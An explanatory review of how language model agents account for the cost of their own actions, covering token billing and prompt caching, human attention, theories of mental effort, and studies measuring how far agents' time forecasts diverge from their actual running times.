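# How language model agents represent the cost of their own actions

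## What does it cost an agent to act, and in what units can it count?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding on the next step. Such agents write software, search the web and place orders, and to plan this work they need to estimate the time and other resources it will take. Their estimates can be far off. In a typical case, a developer asks a coding agent to plan a new feature, and the agent estimates almost a month, with a few days for the database, a week for the server code and another week or two for the interface. Once the developer approves the plan, the same agent finishes the feature in eleven minutes.

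A month would be a reasonable figure in a plan for a human developer, who might need roughly that long, but the agent's own run takes minutes. The run also uses tokens, money and some of the developer's attention, and each of these has its own unit.

### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software on the user's machine combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and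 a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same account of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, re-sends the history and ends the run. The choice of harness can change how many turns an agent takes, even when the model stays the same. *Your agents are not time aware*, a comparison of Claude Code and Codex on long tasks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

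The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a size of up to a million tokens for current Claude models. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so an agent has reason to save space well before the limit. Near the limit, the harness or the provider's server can compact the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version.

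### What a run costs, and who pays

A run has at least six costs, and they do not all fall on the same party.

| Cost | Unit | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time (elapsed time on a clock outside the model) | Seconds to hours | Whoever is waiting for the result |
| Computation | Tokens, which the provider converts into money | Whoever pays the provider |
| Space in the context window | Tokens, up to a fixed maximum | Later steps of the same run, which have less room and lower accuracy |
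| Resources committed in the world | Money, goods, storage, weeks | The owner of the account or the stock |
| Risk of harm or error | Probability and size of a loss | The user, and sometimes people outside the task |
| Human attention | Minutes of a person's time | The person who answers questions and who reviews and repairs the work |

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can predict their remaining costs, distinguishes between an internal budget, the tokens used by the agent's own computation, and an external budget, the money, time or goods its actions commit. Its test of external budgeting uses a simulated warehouse, built from company data, in which an agent makes purchasing decisions over 24 weeks within limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These limits interact, since extra stock can raise revenue but fills the warehouse, and credit improves the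 cash position now but creates repayments later.

An action with a low internal cost can have a high external cost. An order for ten thousand items takes barely more tokens than an order for ten, and a command that deletes a database is shorter than most commands. An agent that tracked only its tokens would assign almost no cost to the large order or the deletion.

Attention is easy to leave out, because no invoice from a model provider lists it. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, include it through a formula for the developer's time on one task:

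time per task = initial scoping and coding + number of rounds × (waiting + review)

They multiply this time by the developer's hourly wage and add the costs of computing and operations. The developer has to wait and review in every round, so hasty work that saves tokens can still raise the total cost if it needs repair. The developer in their case study switched from Claude models to a model on the company's own hardware, and the share of code changes that repaired something rose from 45.9% to 74.9%. They calculate that the switch still cut total cost by 40.1%, provided the company shared the hardware among several uses. The study covers one developer over two consecutive 28-day periods, and the harness changed along with the model, so it cannot show which change caused the extra repairs.

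METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) gives an older estimate of how much human attention an agent's work requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 15 code changes by agents and judged that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each one fit for use in the project. The average was 26 minutes for changes that had already passed all the human-written tests. The original maintainers, who were not the reviewers, had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job. Agents have improved a good deal since August 2025, so the times are out of date, but the finding that code can pass all the tests and still need work is more lasting.

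None of these six costs is the time that a person would need to do the task alone. The quantities are easy to confuse, since both wall-clock time and attention come in minutes too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) keeps them apart. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time people had actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. So a single task has three durations: what a person would need unaided, what a person spends when an agent helps, and how long the agent runs. Nor does human difficulty convert neatly into computation, since it is only a weak guide to token use, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*

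### How the bill builds up

A run consumes many more tokens than its transcript contains. In Codex, each request to the model is independent of the others, so the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. Bolin explains that this design suits customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data.

Suppose that the starting prompt has s tokens and that each call adds k tokens, counting both the model's reply and the tool's output. The first call then processes s tokens of input, the next one s + k, the one after that s + 2k, and so on up to s + (n − 1)k for call number n. The total input over n calls is

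n·s + k·n(n − 1)/2

The part of the total input that depends on k, the number of tokens each call adds, grows with roughly the square of the number of calls, n. With a starting prompt of s = 10,000 tokens, k = 2,000 and n = 50, the transcript ends near 110,000 tokens, about a ninth of a million-token window, but the model has processed 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens of input over the run. A run of 100 calls would process 10.9 million, 3.7 times as much for twice the number of calls.

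Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. The server stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens. Providers charge less for the reused tokens, but they charge for them on every call, and the tokens still take up space in the context window.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for writing to the cache and $0.20 for reading from it. At these prices, the input of the fifty-call run would cost $23.60 without caching and about $1.65 with it, if every call found the earlier text in the cache. Of that $1.65, $1.08 pays for writing 108,000 tokens once and $0.57 for reading them repeatedly. The cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. If the agent stops to ask a question late in the run and the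 person takes ten minutes to answer, the next call has to write some 100,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs about a dollar instead of two cents.

Real bills show the same pattern on a larger scale, with most of the money going to input. Peng and colleagues studied a developer who used Claude Code for 28 days. The agent made 31,901 requests with 15.3 billion tokens of input, about 480,000 per request, and produced 20 million tokens of output. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which cut the cost by 88.6%. At Anthropic's price of $0.50 per million tokens for cached reads on those models, the reads still come to about $7,600, compared with roughly $500 for the output. The imbalance was smaller in the benchmark runs of *Harness or Model?* (2026), where one agent's bill on Claude Opus 4.8 was 58% cache reads, 17% cache writes and 25% output.

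These proportions depend on the model's prices. A cached read costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on Opus 4.8, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2. If the model wrote half of the 2,000 tokens that each call adds in the fifty-call example, its output would cost $2.00 on Fable 5.2, more than all of the input. An agent that had learned one model's cost structure would therefore misjudge the cost of using another. It would also misjudge the cost of a step if it estimated it from the length of its own reply, because the fiftieth call has almost eleven times as much input as the first.

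Bai and colleagues point out that users learn the final cost only when a task ends and pay even if it fails. In *Budgets*, a guide from Anthropic, Avilla (2026) warns that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost" and describes a spending cap that pauses the session when the total reaches it. The platform enforces the cap, so it works whether or not the model has an estimate of its spending.

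### What information reaches the model

The text on which developers train language models contains many human durations, because project plans, software manuals and accounts of finished work often state how long people took or expected to take. From such text a model can acquire a human-time prior, an expectation of how long people need for a given task. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model generating text has access to human task durations from training, and to the current time if someone supplies it, but not to its own generation speed or the time elapsed during generation. That speed also depends on where the model runs. By Garikaparthi's figures, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center processor, 8 seconds through a provider's interface and 20 seconds on a home graphics card.

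Agents are better placed to judge elapsed time than a model that answers a single question, because their tools' output often includes times. Test programs report how many seconds they ran, file listings carry dates, and logs carry timestamps. Every session that *Your agents are not time aware* examined contained some evidence of this kind. When the agents had a tool that returned the elapsed time, they reported the length of a finished run correctly almost every time. When the researchers gave the models transcripts outside the harness and removed all mentions of time, errors were twice as large as with the mentions left in. An agent's apparent sense of time may therefore come mostly from reading the times recorded in its transcript. These help it judge how long past work took, but they help much less with forecasts, because a run has no timestamps from the work when it starts.

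Token counts aren't visible by default either. According to Anthropic, only two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of the space left in the context window. Developers can turn on a countdown for many newer models, but Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as advisory, meaning the model uses it to pace its work but can overrun it. The countdown is not available in Claude Code.

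This countdown also differs from the bill because it subtracts only new material, meaning the text the model generates and the tool results it has not processed before. In the fifty-call example, it would fall by about 100,000 tokens while the provider processed 2.95 million input tokens. Either figure could be given as the number of tokens the run used, so an agent that reports the smaller one can be right about its budget but wrong by a factor of almost thirty about the number of tokens the bill is based on.

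### Three senses of "represent"

An agent can represent a cost in three senses. It can state an estimate when asked. Its choices can imply a cost, as when it abandons a long approach for a short one or declines to start a task. The model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, may also contain a quantity that tracks the cost. Researchers can look for such a quantity by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict the cost from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A self-cost estimate is what an agent states, or acts as if it believed, about the resources its own actions will use.

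The cost an agent states, the cost its choices imply, and any estimate it holds internally can disagree. In *Your agents are not time aware*, Codex, running GPT-5.5, rebuilt existing programs from their compiled versions and documentation. It predicted 72 minutes per task on average and stopped after 17.5. Its successor in the same harness stopped after about thirty minutes almost regardless of how complex the task was. That looks more like a habit of stopping than a sign that the model held a better estimate than the one it stated, so an agent's choice can imply a cost that the model never calculated.

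A model's stated estimate also depends on whether the question is about itself or a human. When the same researchers asked how long it would take to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Claude Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes (one working day) for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two working years) for a human expert. So the model does not simply reuse the human figure for itself, although its estimates for itself were still too long on average.

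Training results offer some evidence that a model can have information its answers don't reflect. Lin and colleagues asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether an agent could still finish a task within its budget, and it was right 25.5% of the time. After training on example answers, it was right about 90% of the time, and they conclude that the ability had been latent. If so, the model's first answers didn't reflect what it could already estimate, which would fit the introspection research Garikaparthi cites, in which models have only narrow and brittle access to their own internal states. But example answers can also teach a model which verdict is usually correct in a given environment, and the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned this or began using an estimate it already had.

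## What do theories of mental effort say a cost estimate is for?

In several recent theories, the feeling of mental effort is a kind of cost estimate that helps a person decide whether to continue a task, ease off or switch to another. An agent faces a similar decision each time it could take another step, although someone else may bear the cost of that step.

### Effort as the value of the next-best task

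Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argue in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* that some mental processes can serve only a few tasks at a time, especially the executive functions, which include planning, self-control and holding information in mind. Using these processes for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of their best alternative use. In their account, the brain weighs its estimate of this cost against the benefits of the current task, and the person feels the result as effort. Because the feeling is unpleasant, it pushes the person to put less into the task, and performance drops if nothing offsets the push.

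For example, a student doing long multiplication with a phone on the desk could use the same attention for something more enjoyable, so on this theory the arithmetic feels harder than it would without the phone. The student may pick up the phone, or keep multiplying while daydreaming, which uses some of the same processes and slows the arithmetic.

Kurzban and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to the view that self-control uses up a physical resource. Roy Baumeister and other psychologists had argued that one act of self-control leaves less of the resource for the next, which they called ego depletion, and some suggested that the resource was blood glucose. In their simplest forms, the two accounts lead to different predictions.

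| Change | If effort depletes a resource | If effort reflects opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for the current task rises | Little improvement once the resource is low | Performance recovers, because the task is now worth more than the alternatives |
| A more attractive alternative appears | No change | The task feels harder and performance falls |
| The task goes on for a long time | Performance falls as the resource runs down | Performance falls only if the alternatives gain value relative to the task |

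The contrast is less sharp if people save a scarce resource for later. The resource then has an opportunity cost, because using it on one task leaves less for others, and a large enough reward would justify using the reserve. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (2015) takes this approach, treating mental cost as a question of how to allocate energy. It measures people's aversion to thinking by the reward they give up to avoid it.

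### One rule for carrying on or stopping

The theory of the expected value of control, which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen published in 2013, describes the decision more formally. It concerns cognitive control, the ability to override a habit or a distraction in favor of a goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* says the theory aims to explain "whether, where, and how much" control people use. For each kind and amount of control, the theory multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of the control itself. People should choose the kind and amount with the highest total.

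It follows that a large reward justifies effort only if the effort makes the reward more likely. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* and found that people used more cognitive control when the reward was larger and when it depended more on their performance.

Computer scientists came to a similar idea by asking how long a program should compute before it acts. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with its own value. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the deliberation. Resource-rational analysis (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same standard to human thought. It judges a way of thinking by how well it balances decision quality against the cost of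 reaching the decision, so a rough shortcut can be rational when careful thought takes too much effort.

Oh and Gobet also describe a 2024 model of memory by Callaway and colleagues, in which people use an estimate of this kind to decide how long to keep trying to remember something. People often feel that they know a name they can't yet recall. In the model, they keep searching if that feeling is strong and stop early if it is weak, rather than waste time on a name that probably won't come.

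These theories differ over what counts as a cost, but one rule captures the decision they have in common:

continue while the expected gain from the next step > its direct cost + its opportunity cost

The direct cost of a step is whatever it uses up or makes worse, such as money, energy or comfort. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the time and capacity the step takes up.

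Suppose a programmer is looking for a bug, and fixing it is worth $200. An hour of searching costs $5 in computing, and the programmer's next-best work is worth $40 an hour, so each hour costs $45. The chance of finding the bug is 50% in the first hour and, if the search keeps failing, 30%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 2% in the following hours. The expected gain from each successive hour is therefore $100, $60, $30, $16, $8 and $4.

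The programmer should stop after two hours, because a third hour would cost $45 and bring only $30. If the other work were worth only $15 an hour, each hour of searching would cost $20, and the third hour would be worthwhile but not the fourth. With nothing else to do, the programmer would pay only the $5 an hour and should search for five hours. Only the value of the alternative differs between the three cases. The hours already spent don't affect the decision, because stopping can't recover them.

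The rule counts only the gain from the next step, which is sometimes too short a horizon. After two hours, the programmer could spend the third hour writing a test that reproduces the bug. The test fixes nothing by itself, so its immediate gain is zero and the rule would end the search. But if the test raised the chance of success in the fourth hour to 60%, the two hours together would bring $120 for $90. Some of the planning models that Oh and Gobet review address this by including the value of the later computations that a step makes possible.

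### Putting a price on effort

To use the rule, a person needs the gain and the costs in the same unit. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced a way to express mental effort in dollars. In the study, 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88 practiced a memory task called the N-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant presses a button to show whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back requires remembering only the previous letter, while the 4-back requires remembering the last four in order.

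Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The offer for the 1-back started at $1, rose when they chose the harder level, and fell when they chose the 1-back. Each adjustment was half the size of the one before, and after six choices the offer was close to the amount at which the participant had no preference. Participants afterwards repeated one of the tasks they had picked and received the money. Payment depended on keeping up the effort, whatever the score, so they had no reason to avoid the harder level for fear of losing the money.

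On average, the younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The older adults would give up $1.60. People varied widely in both groups, from those who took the easy level for almost any amount of money to those who always preferred the harder one. Accuracy also fell at the harder levels, but after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and response time, the level still predicted how much people discounted the reward.

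Every level took the same time, so the 4-back did not keep anyone from other activities for longer. The result could still reflect an opportunity cost if the 4-back occupies mental processes that the 1-back leaves free for other thoughts. But it fits equally well with the idea that hard thinking is unpleasant in itself, because a price shows only how much people dislike a task, not why they dislike it.

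To separate the two, an experiment has to change the value of the alternatives while the task stays the same. *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* (Otto and Daw, 2019) did this by varying the reward per trial. In the first experiment, 32 people had 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could. Each trial gave them up to 600 milliseconds to judge which of two squares contained more dots. Before each judgment, they saw how many cents a correct answer would earn, which drifted up and down over the session. When recent trials had paid well, the opportunity cost of time was high, because every second spent on the current trial delayed more money.

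People answered faster and less accurately when the average reward rate was high, while the reward offered on the current trial had no significant effect. The regression coefficients imply that a rise of one standard deviation in the average rate shortened a typical response of about 430 milliseconds by only about 4 milliseconds. The same rise lowered accuracy from roughly 65% to 61%.

Two further experiments suggest that people were not simply trading accuracy for speed. In one, participants had to respond to the color of a circle and ignore its position, and accuracy fell by more than the faster responses could explain. In the other, participants switched between two task rules. Slower answers were no more accurate than fast ones, but accuracy still fell when the reward rate was high. Otto and Daw tentatively suggest that people withdraw effort by reflex when time is valuable, even when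 this loses them money. If so, people respond to the quantity in the rule but don't always make the decision the rule recommends.

### Objections to cost-based accounts

In *Can tasks be inherently boring?* (2013), Charney objects that if the only cost of a task is the value of its alternatives, the task itself costs nothing. He imagines two studies with the same pay and duration. In one, participants watch the second hand of a clock for three hours, and in the other they fly a simulated spacecraft. Participants give up the same alternatives in both, yet everyone would choose the spacecraft. Charney thinks boredom comes first and makes the alternatives look attractive.

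This is a good objection to a theory in which opportunity cost is the only cost. But Kurzban and colleagues describe opportunity cost as acting together with other costs and benefits, and the rule can account for both of Charney's cases. The tedium of the clock is a direct cost, and the fun of the simulator is part of the gain.

The effect of time on task is harder to explain. In a 1912 experiment, people who multiplied four-digit numbers for several days found the work harder and did it worse as they went on. In *Maximising utility does not promote survival* (2013), Cohen and Saling ask why repeating a task should make the alternatives to it more valuable. Kurzban and colleagues had suggested that a bias toward trying new things protects people from investing too much in a task they overvalue. Cohen and Saling reply that people could just as easily overvalue the alternatives.

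*The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* (Daw, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) treats fatigue and boredom as measures of opportunity cost that the brain tracks over time while it balances competing demands. This cost could rise during a task if the demands the person is neglecting become more pressing.

Another explanation is that long effort makes the brain less able to continue. In *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019) accept that people weigh costs against benefits, but they propose that intensive use weakens connections within the brain network that produces effortful control, and that the network needs time to recover after the task ends. In the rule, this fatigue would be a direct cost that grows with every step. It could also explain why people tire during a task when they have no real alternative. André and colleagues point out that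 opportunity cost may be close to zero when only one response would prevent immediate death.

The evidence that effort on one task harms performance on the next was already in doubt in 2013. A meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues had put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. Another commentary on the opportunity-cost article corrected this figure for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method gave 0.25 and another −0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. A small or absent effect would weaken the resource account most, but would also leave the opportunity-cost account with less to explain.

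Some people choose the harder task even when the reward is no higher. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) had 100 students choose repeatedly between an easy judgment about letters and a harder one about prime numbers. Most preferred the letters. Students switched to the numbers more often when the possible reward had just gone up, although the reward did not depend on which task they picked. Skill or enjoyment could make the harder task feel easy for some people, but neither explains why a higher reward would draw them to it. Dreisbach and Jurczyk mention an alternative explanation, that an unexpected rise in reward may make people readier to switch tasks, whichever one they were doing, in which case some of these choices would not come from weighing costs.

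Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject the idea that the feeling of effort signals cost, because no single definition of cost covers both of their main examples. In the first, reading a difficult book takes effort while television is tempting, but the effort disappears once the book becomes absorbing, even though television is as good as before. The feeling therefore seems to depend on the value of the alternative relative to the current activity. In the second, a cyclist climbing a steep hill to a party feels effort however good they expect the party to be, so here the feeling seems to depend on an absolute cost.

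Holton and Holton say that many costs affect decisions without feeling like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks trouble with the teacher, and that risk may persuade the child to stop, but watching television does not feel effortful. They propose that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as fatigue, pain or frustration, that prompts some behavior. Someone who keeps trying to fix a laptop despite mounting frustration feels effort, and the effort ends when they close the lid, even though the frustration continues.

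These objections weaken the theory of the feeling more than they weaken the rule. The rule separates the two kinds of cost, so a better party raises the gain from cycling without changing the direct cost of the hill. The child's decision also fits the rule, which requires only that a cost affect the choice, whether or not anyone feels it.

### Whose opportunity cost does an agent's work incur?

The psychological theories are about people, and applying them to agents takes a further argument. Kurzban and colleagues' account depends on a capacity that can serve only a few tasks at once. A provider can run many copies of the same model, and if there are enough processors, a copy that spends an hour on one user's bug doesn't prevent another from helping someone else. A copy also often has just one task, and when it stops, the run ends without the copy moving on to something more valuable. In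 such a run, continuing doesn't keep the model from other work, so any opportunity cost must fall elsewhere.

Part of the cost of an agent's action falls on later steps of the same run, because each step takes up space in the context window. This is the closest match to the limited mental processes in the theory of human effort, since competing uses share one fixed capacity. The loss of accuracy when the window is full also resembles fatigue, but a tired person has to rest, whereas an agent can start a new run with an almost empty window.

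The user bears another part of the cost, in money that could have bought something else and in time spent waiting. Suppose an agent's next step would cost $0.50 in tokens, take three minutes and has an expected gain of $2. If the user is sitting idle and values their time at $60 an hour, the wait costs $3, and the agent should stop and hand over what it has. If the user has gone to bed, the wait costs nothing, and the agent should continue. An agent could therefore count its tokens perfectly and still make the wrong choice if it didn't know whether the user was waiting.

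A run can also delay other customers' runs, but only when the provider's processors are busy. The price of tokens may already account for some of this delay. If so, an agent that added a separate charge for using shared capacity would count that part twice.

An agent can also use copies of itself to try several solutions at once, which a person working alone can't do. Suppose a task has two possible solutions, each of which takes ten minutes and $1 to try. The one that looks cheaper works half the time, and the other always works. Trying the cheaper-looking one first takes 15 minutes and $1.50 on average, while running both at once takes ten minutes and $2. The parallel run saves five minutes for an extra $0.50, which is a good trade if the user values the time at more than $6 an hour. A person would have to decide which solution to try first, but an agent may do better to estimate how much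 the user would pay to avoid waiting.

Developers can also build a cost into training. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that rewards a language model for useful reasoning and charges it for length:

reward = log P(correct answer with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. With γ = 0.001, a 500-token chain of reasoning incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the reasoning raises P from 20% to 80%, the natural log of P rises by about 1.39, which outweighs the penalty. Going from 90% to 95% adds only about 0.05, so the model would do better to answer at once. Models trained this way learned to write shorter reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones.

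The developer chooses γ, so the model learns the cost the developer assigns to a token. A single value can't suit both a user who is waiting for the answer and one who is asleep. Still, the training shows that a cost can affect how much a model reasons even if the model never states an estimate.

If a model avoided costly steps, that would be evidence about its decisions, but it wouldn't show that the model feels effort or experiences anything at all. Kurzban and colleagues say that effort in people is the felt output of a calculation, but the calculation could take place without the feeling. Holton and Holton's example of the child shows that even in people, a cost can change what someone does without making it feel like work.

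## Do agents estimate their own working time in human hours?

To decide whether another step is worth doing, an agent needs some idea of how long it will take. The agent that planned a month for a feature it finished in eleven minutes seems to have estimated a human developer's working time instead of its own. Programmers tell many such stories, but they tend to repeat the most striking ones, so the stories can't show how often agents make this error or why. To find out, researchers have asked models for estimates and then timed the work.

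### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug, summarizing a document or writing a haiku. Before each task, the model estimated how long it would need. Garikaparthi then measured the time from the request to the end of the response, which was usually between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation of estimated with actual time |
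|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically gave estimates several times too long, while the two small open models typically underestimated. The open models' estimates had no significant correlation with the real times. OLMo3-7B estimated 1.79 times the real duration for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for the hardest ones, which would happen if its estimates varied less than the real durations.

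GPT-5 also has an effort setting that controls how much reasoning it does. Its median overestimate was 7.78 times at minimal effort and 3.78 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra time spent reasoning, which brought the real duration closer to what the model would have guessed anyway.

With its optional thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Its estimates probably included part of the extra time, because if the responses took three to five times as long, the estimates must have risen too for the ratio to fall by only a quarter. Garikaparthi concludes instead that the estimates leave out the time the model's reasoning takes.

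A model that can't estimate durations in seconds might still be able to pick the longer of two tasks. On randomly chosen pairs, the models were almost always right, but in many of those pairs one task took two to four times as long as the other, and simple rules of thumb were enough to tell them apart. Garikaparthi built 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task that looked harder was quicker. On those 11, GPT-5 was right on 2, GPT-4o on 6 and each open model on 5.

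Garikaparthi takes GPT-5's low score as evidence that the model judges duration by apparent difficulty. The result is suggestive, but it rests on very few pairs of tasks, and some pairs barely differed in duration, such as a caching program that took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle that took 10.1. Random guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, and with four models taking the test, there is roughly a one in eight chance that at least one would do so badly by luck.

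Garikaparthi also tested six tasks that required an agent with a command line, Python and a text editor, such as building a web page or refactoring old code. GPT-5 completed each task in 41 to 75 seconds, but its estimates work out to between 4 and 25 minutes. GPT-4o overestimated its two shortest runs by factors of 11 and 15. Its other four runs failed after about ten minutes each, and its estimates for them were 0.4 to 2 times the real duration. These estimates were closer only because the agent was stuck for roughly as long as it had expected to work.

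### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Current agents often work for much longer than this. The program-rebuilding tasks in *Your agents are not time aware* come from ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that agents have to complete without internet access. The agent had to state its time estimate in the first line of its reply and then do the work.

| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
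| Mean estimate | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Mean running time | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Estimates within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both models estimated roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 looks far more accurate than GPT-5.5 because it happened to run for about that long. On the tasks Opus finished in under 25 minutes, both models overestimated by about the same amount.

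The compression exponent measures how closely the estimates follow the length of the task. It is the slope β in

log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

When a run takes ten times longer, the fitted estimate becomes 10^β times longer, where β is the slope. That is ten times longer with a slope of 1, but only about 1.7 times longer with a slope of 0.24, so an agent that expected 60 minutes for a one-hour job would expect about 104 minutes for a ten-hour one. A slope of 1 doesn't mean the estimates are right, since an agent that always estimates twice the true time also has a slope of 1.

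Chance can also lower the slope. An agent may take 20 minutes over a task on one run and 40 on the next, a difference nobody could predict from the task description. If half the variance in log running time came from such chance, even the best possible forecaster would have a slope of about 0.5. ProgramBench tasks are all of one type and GPT-5.5's runs lasted between 5 and 38 minutes, so chance may partly explain why the figures in the table are low.

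Asking for an estimate at the start of a run could also change how long the agent works. The researchers therefore asked for it in a separate session and tested two newer models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the agent the task prompt alone, the prompt with documentation, or a working environment where it could try out the program. The extra information didn't make the estimates more accurate, and it made Sol's estimates longer.

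The same researchers then built a broader test from 18 existing benchmarks, with tasks ranging from science questions to software engineering and automated research. Across 235 tasks and 470 sessions, Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of about 3 and Sol by a factor of about 7. The overestimates were largest on short tasks, and some forecasts for tasks that took several hours were about right.

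If an agent gives up early, its forecast will look too long even if it would have been right for the complete job. To check for this, the researchers looked only at runs that scored at least 95%. Fable 5 still overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 over 124 tasks, and Sol by a factor of 9.9 over 136 tasks, so giving up early can't explain the error. Sol's figure may have risen because successful runs include a larger share of the short, easy tasks that agents overestimate most.

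### Estimates from newer models

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked each agent to forecast its working time in one session and timed the agent in another, with no time limit or requested duration. They repeated the test in October on a revised set of 222 tasks, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra alongside Sol.

| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
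|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Typical error in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The average overestimate is small for Fable 5.1 and Astra because forecasts that were too short partly cancel those that were too long. The typical error, which counts misses in both directions, was still nearly a factor of three for each model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that people, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

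Fable's average overestimate fell from about 3 times in version 5 to 1.3 times in version 5.1. Sol's also fell, from about 7 times to 3 times, even though Sol was the same model in both tests, so some of the change must come from the tasks or the set-up. For example, short exam questions made up a third of the tasks in the first test and less than a quarter in the second.

The slopes near 1 also seem to contradict the flat guesses on ProgramBench, but both results could be right if agents have a stock figure for each type of task. Suppose an agent expected two minutes for every science question and ninety minutes for every program it had to rebuild. Its forecasts would correlate quite well with running time across all tasks, because the programs take much longer than the questions, but they wouldn't correlate at all within either group.

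### Human time, discounted human time or a stock guess

The overestimates have at least three possible explanations. The agent may report the time it has learned to expect a person to take, without converting it to its own working time. It may start from the human figure and shorten it too little. Or it may give one stock guess for any task that looks large. General caution about costs is a less likely cause, because Bai and colleagues found that agents underestimate their token use.

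Models learn a good deal about human time from text. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer. The models showed every illusion the human participants did, such as judging that an empty evening drags more than a busy one, and on average they showed it more strongly. These results don't show whether a model uses human durations to estimate how long its own work takes.

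*Your agents are not time aware* tested this more directly. Over 4,100 sessions, it asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", with the rest of the question unchanged. To check the effect of wording alone, it also replaced "complete" with "finish", which changed the estimates by about 10%, and "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert", which changed them by 3%.

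Asking about a person's time instead of the model's own had a much larger effect. Fable's estimates for a person were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The two estimates would have been the same if the models had given human times as their own, so the results count against unconverted human times as a general explanation for how models estimate their own time.

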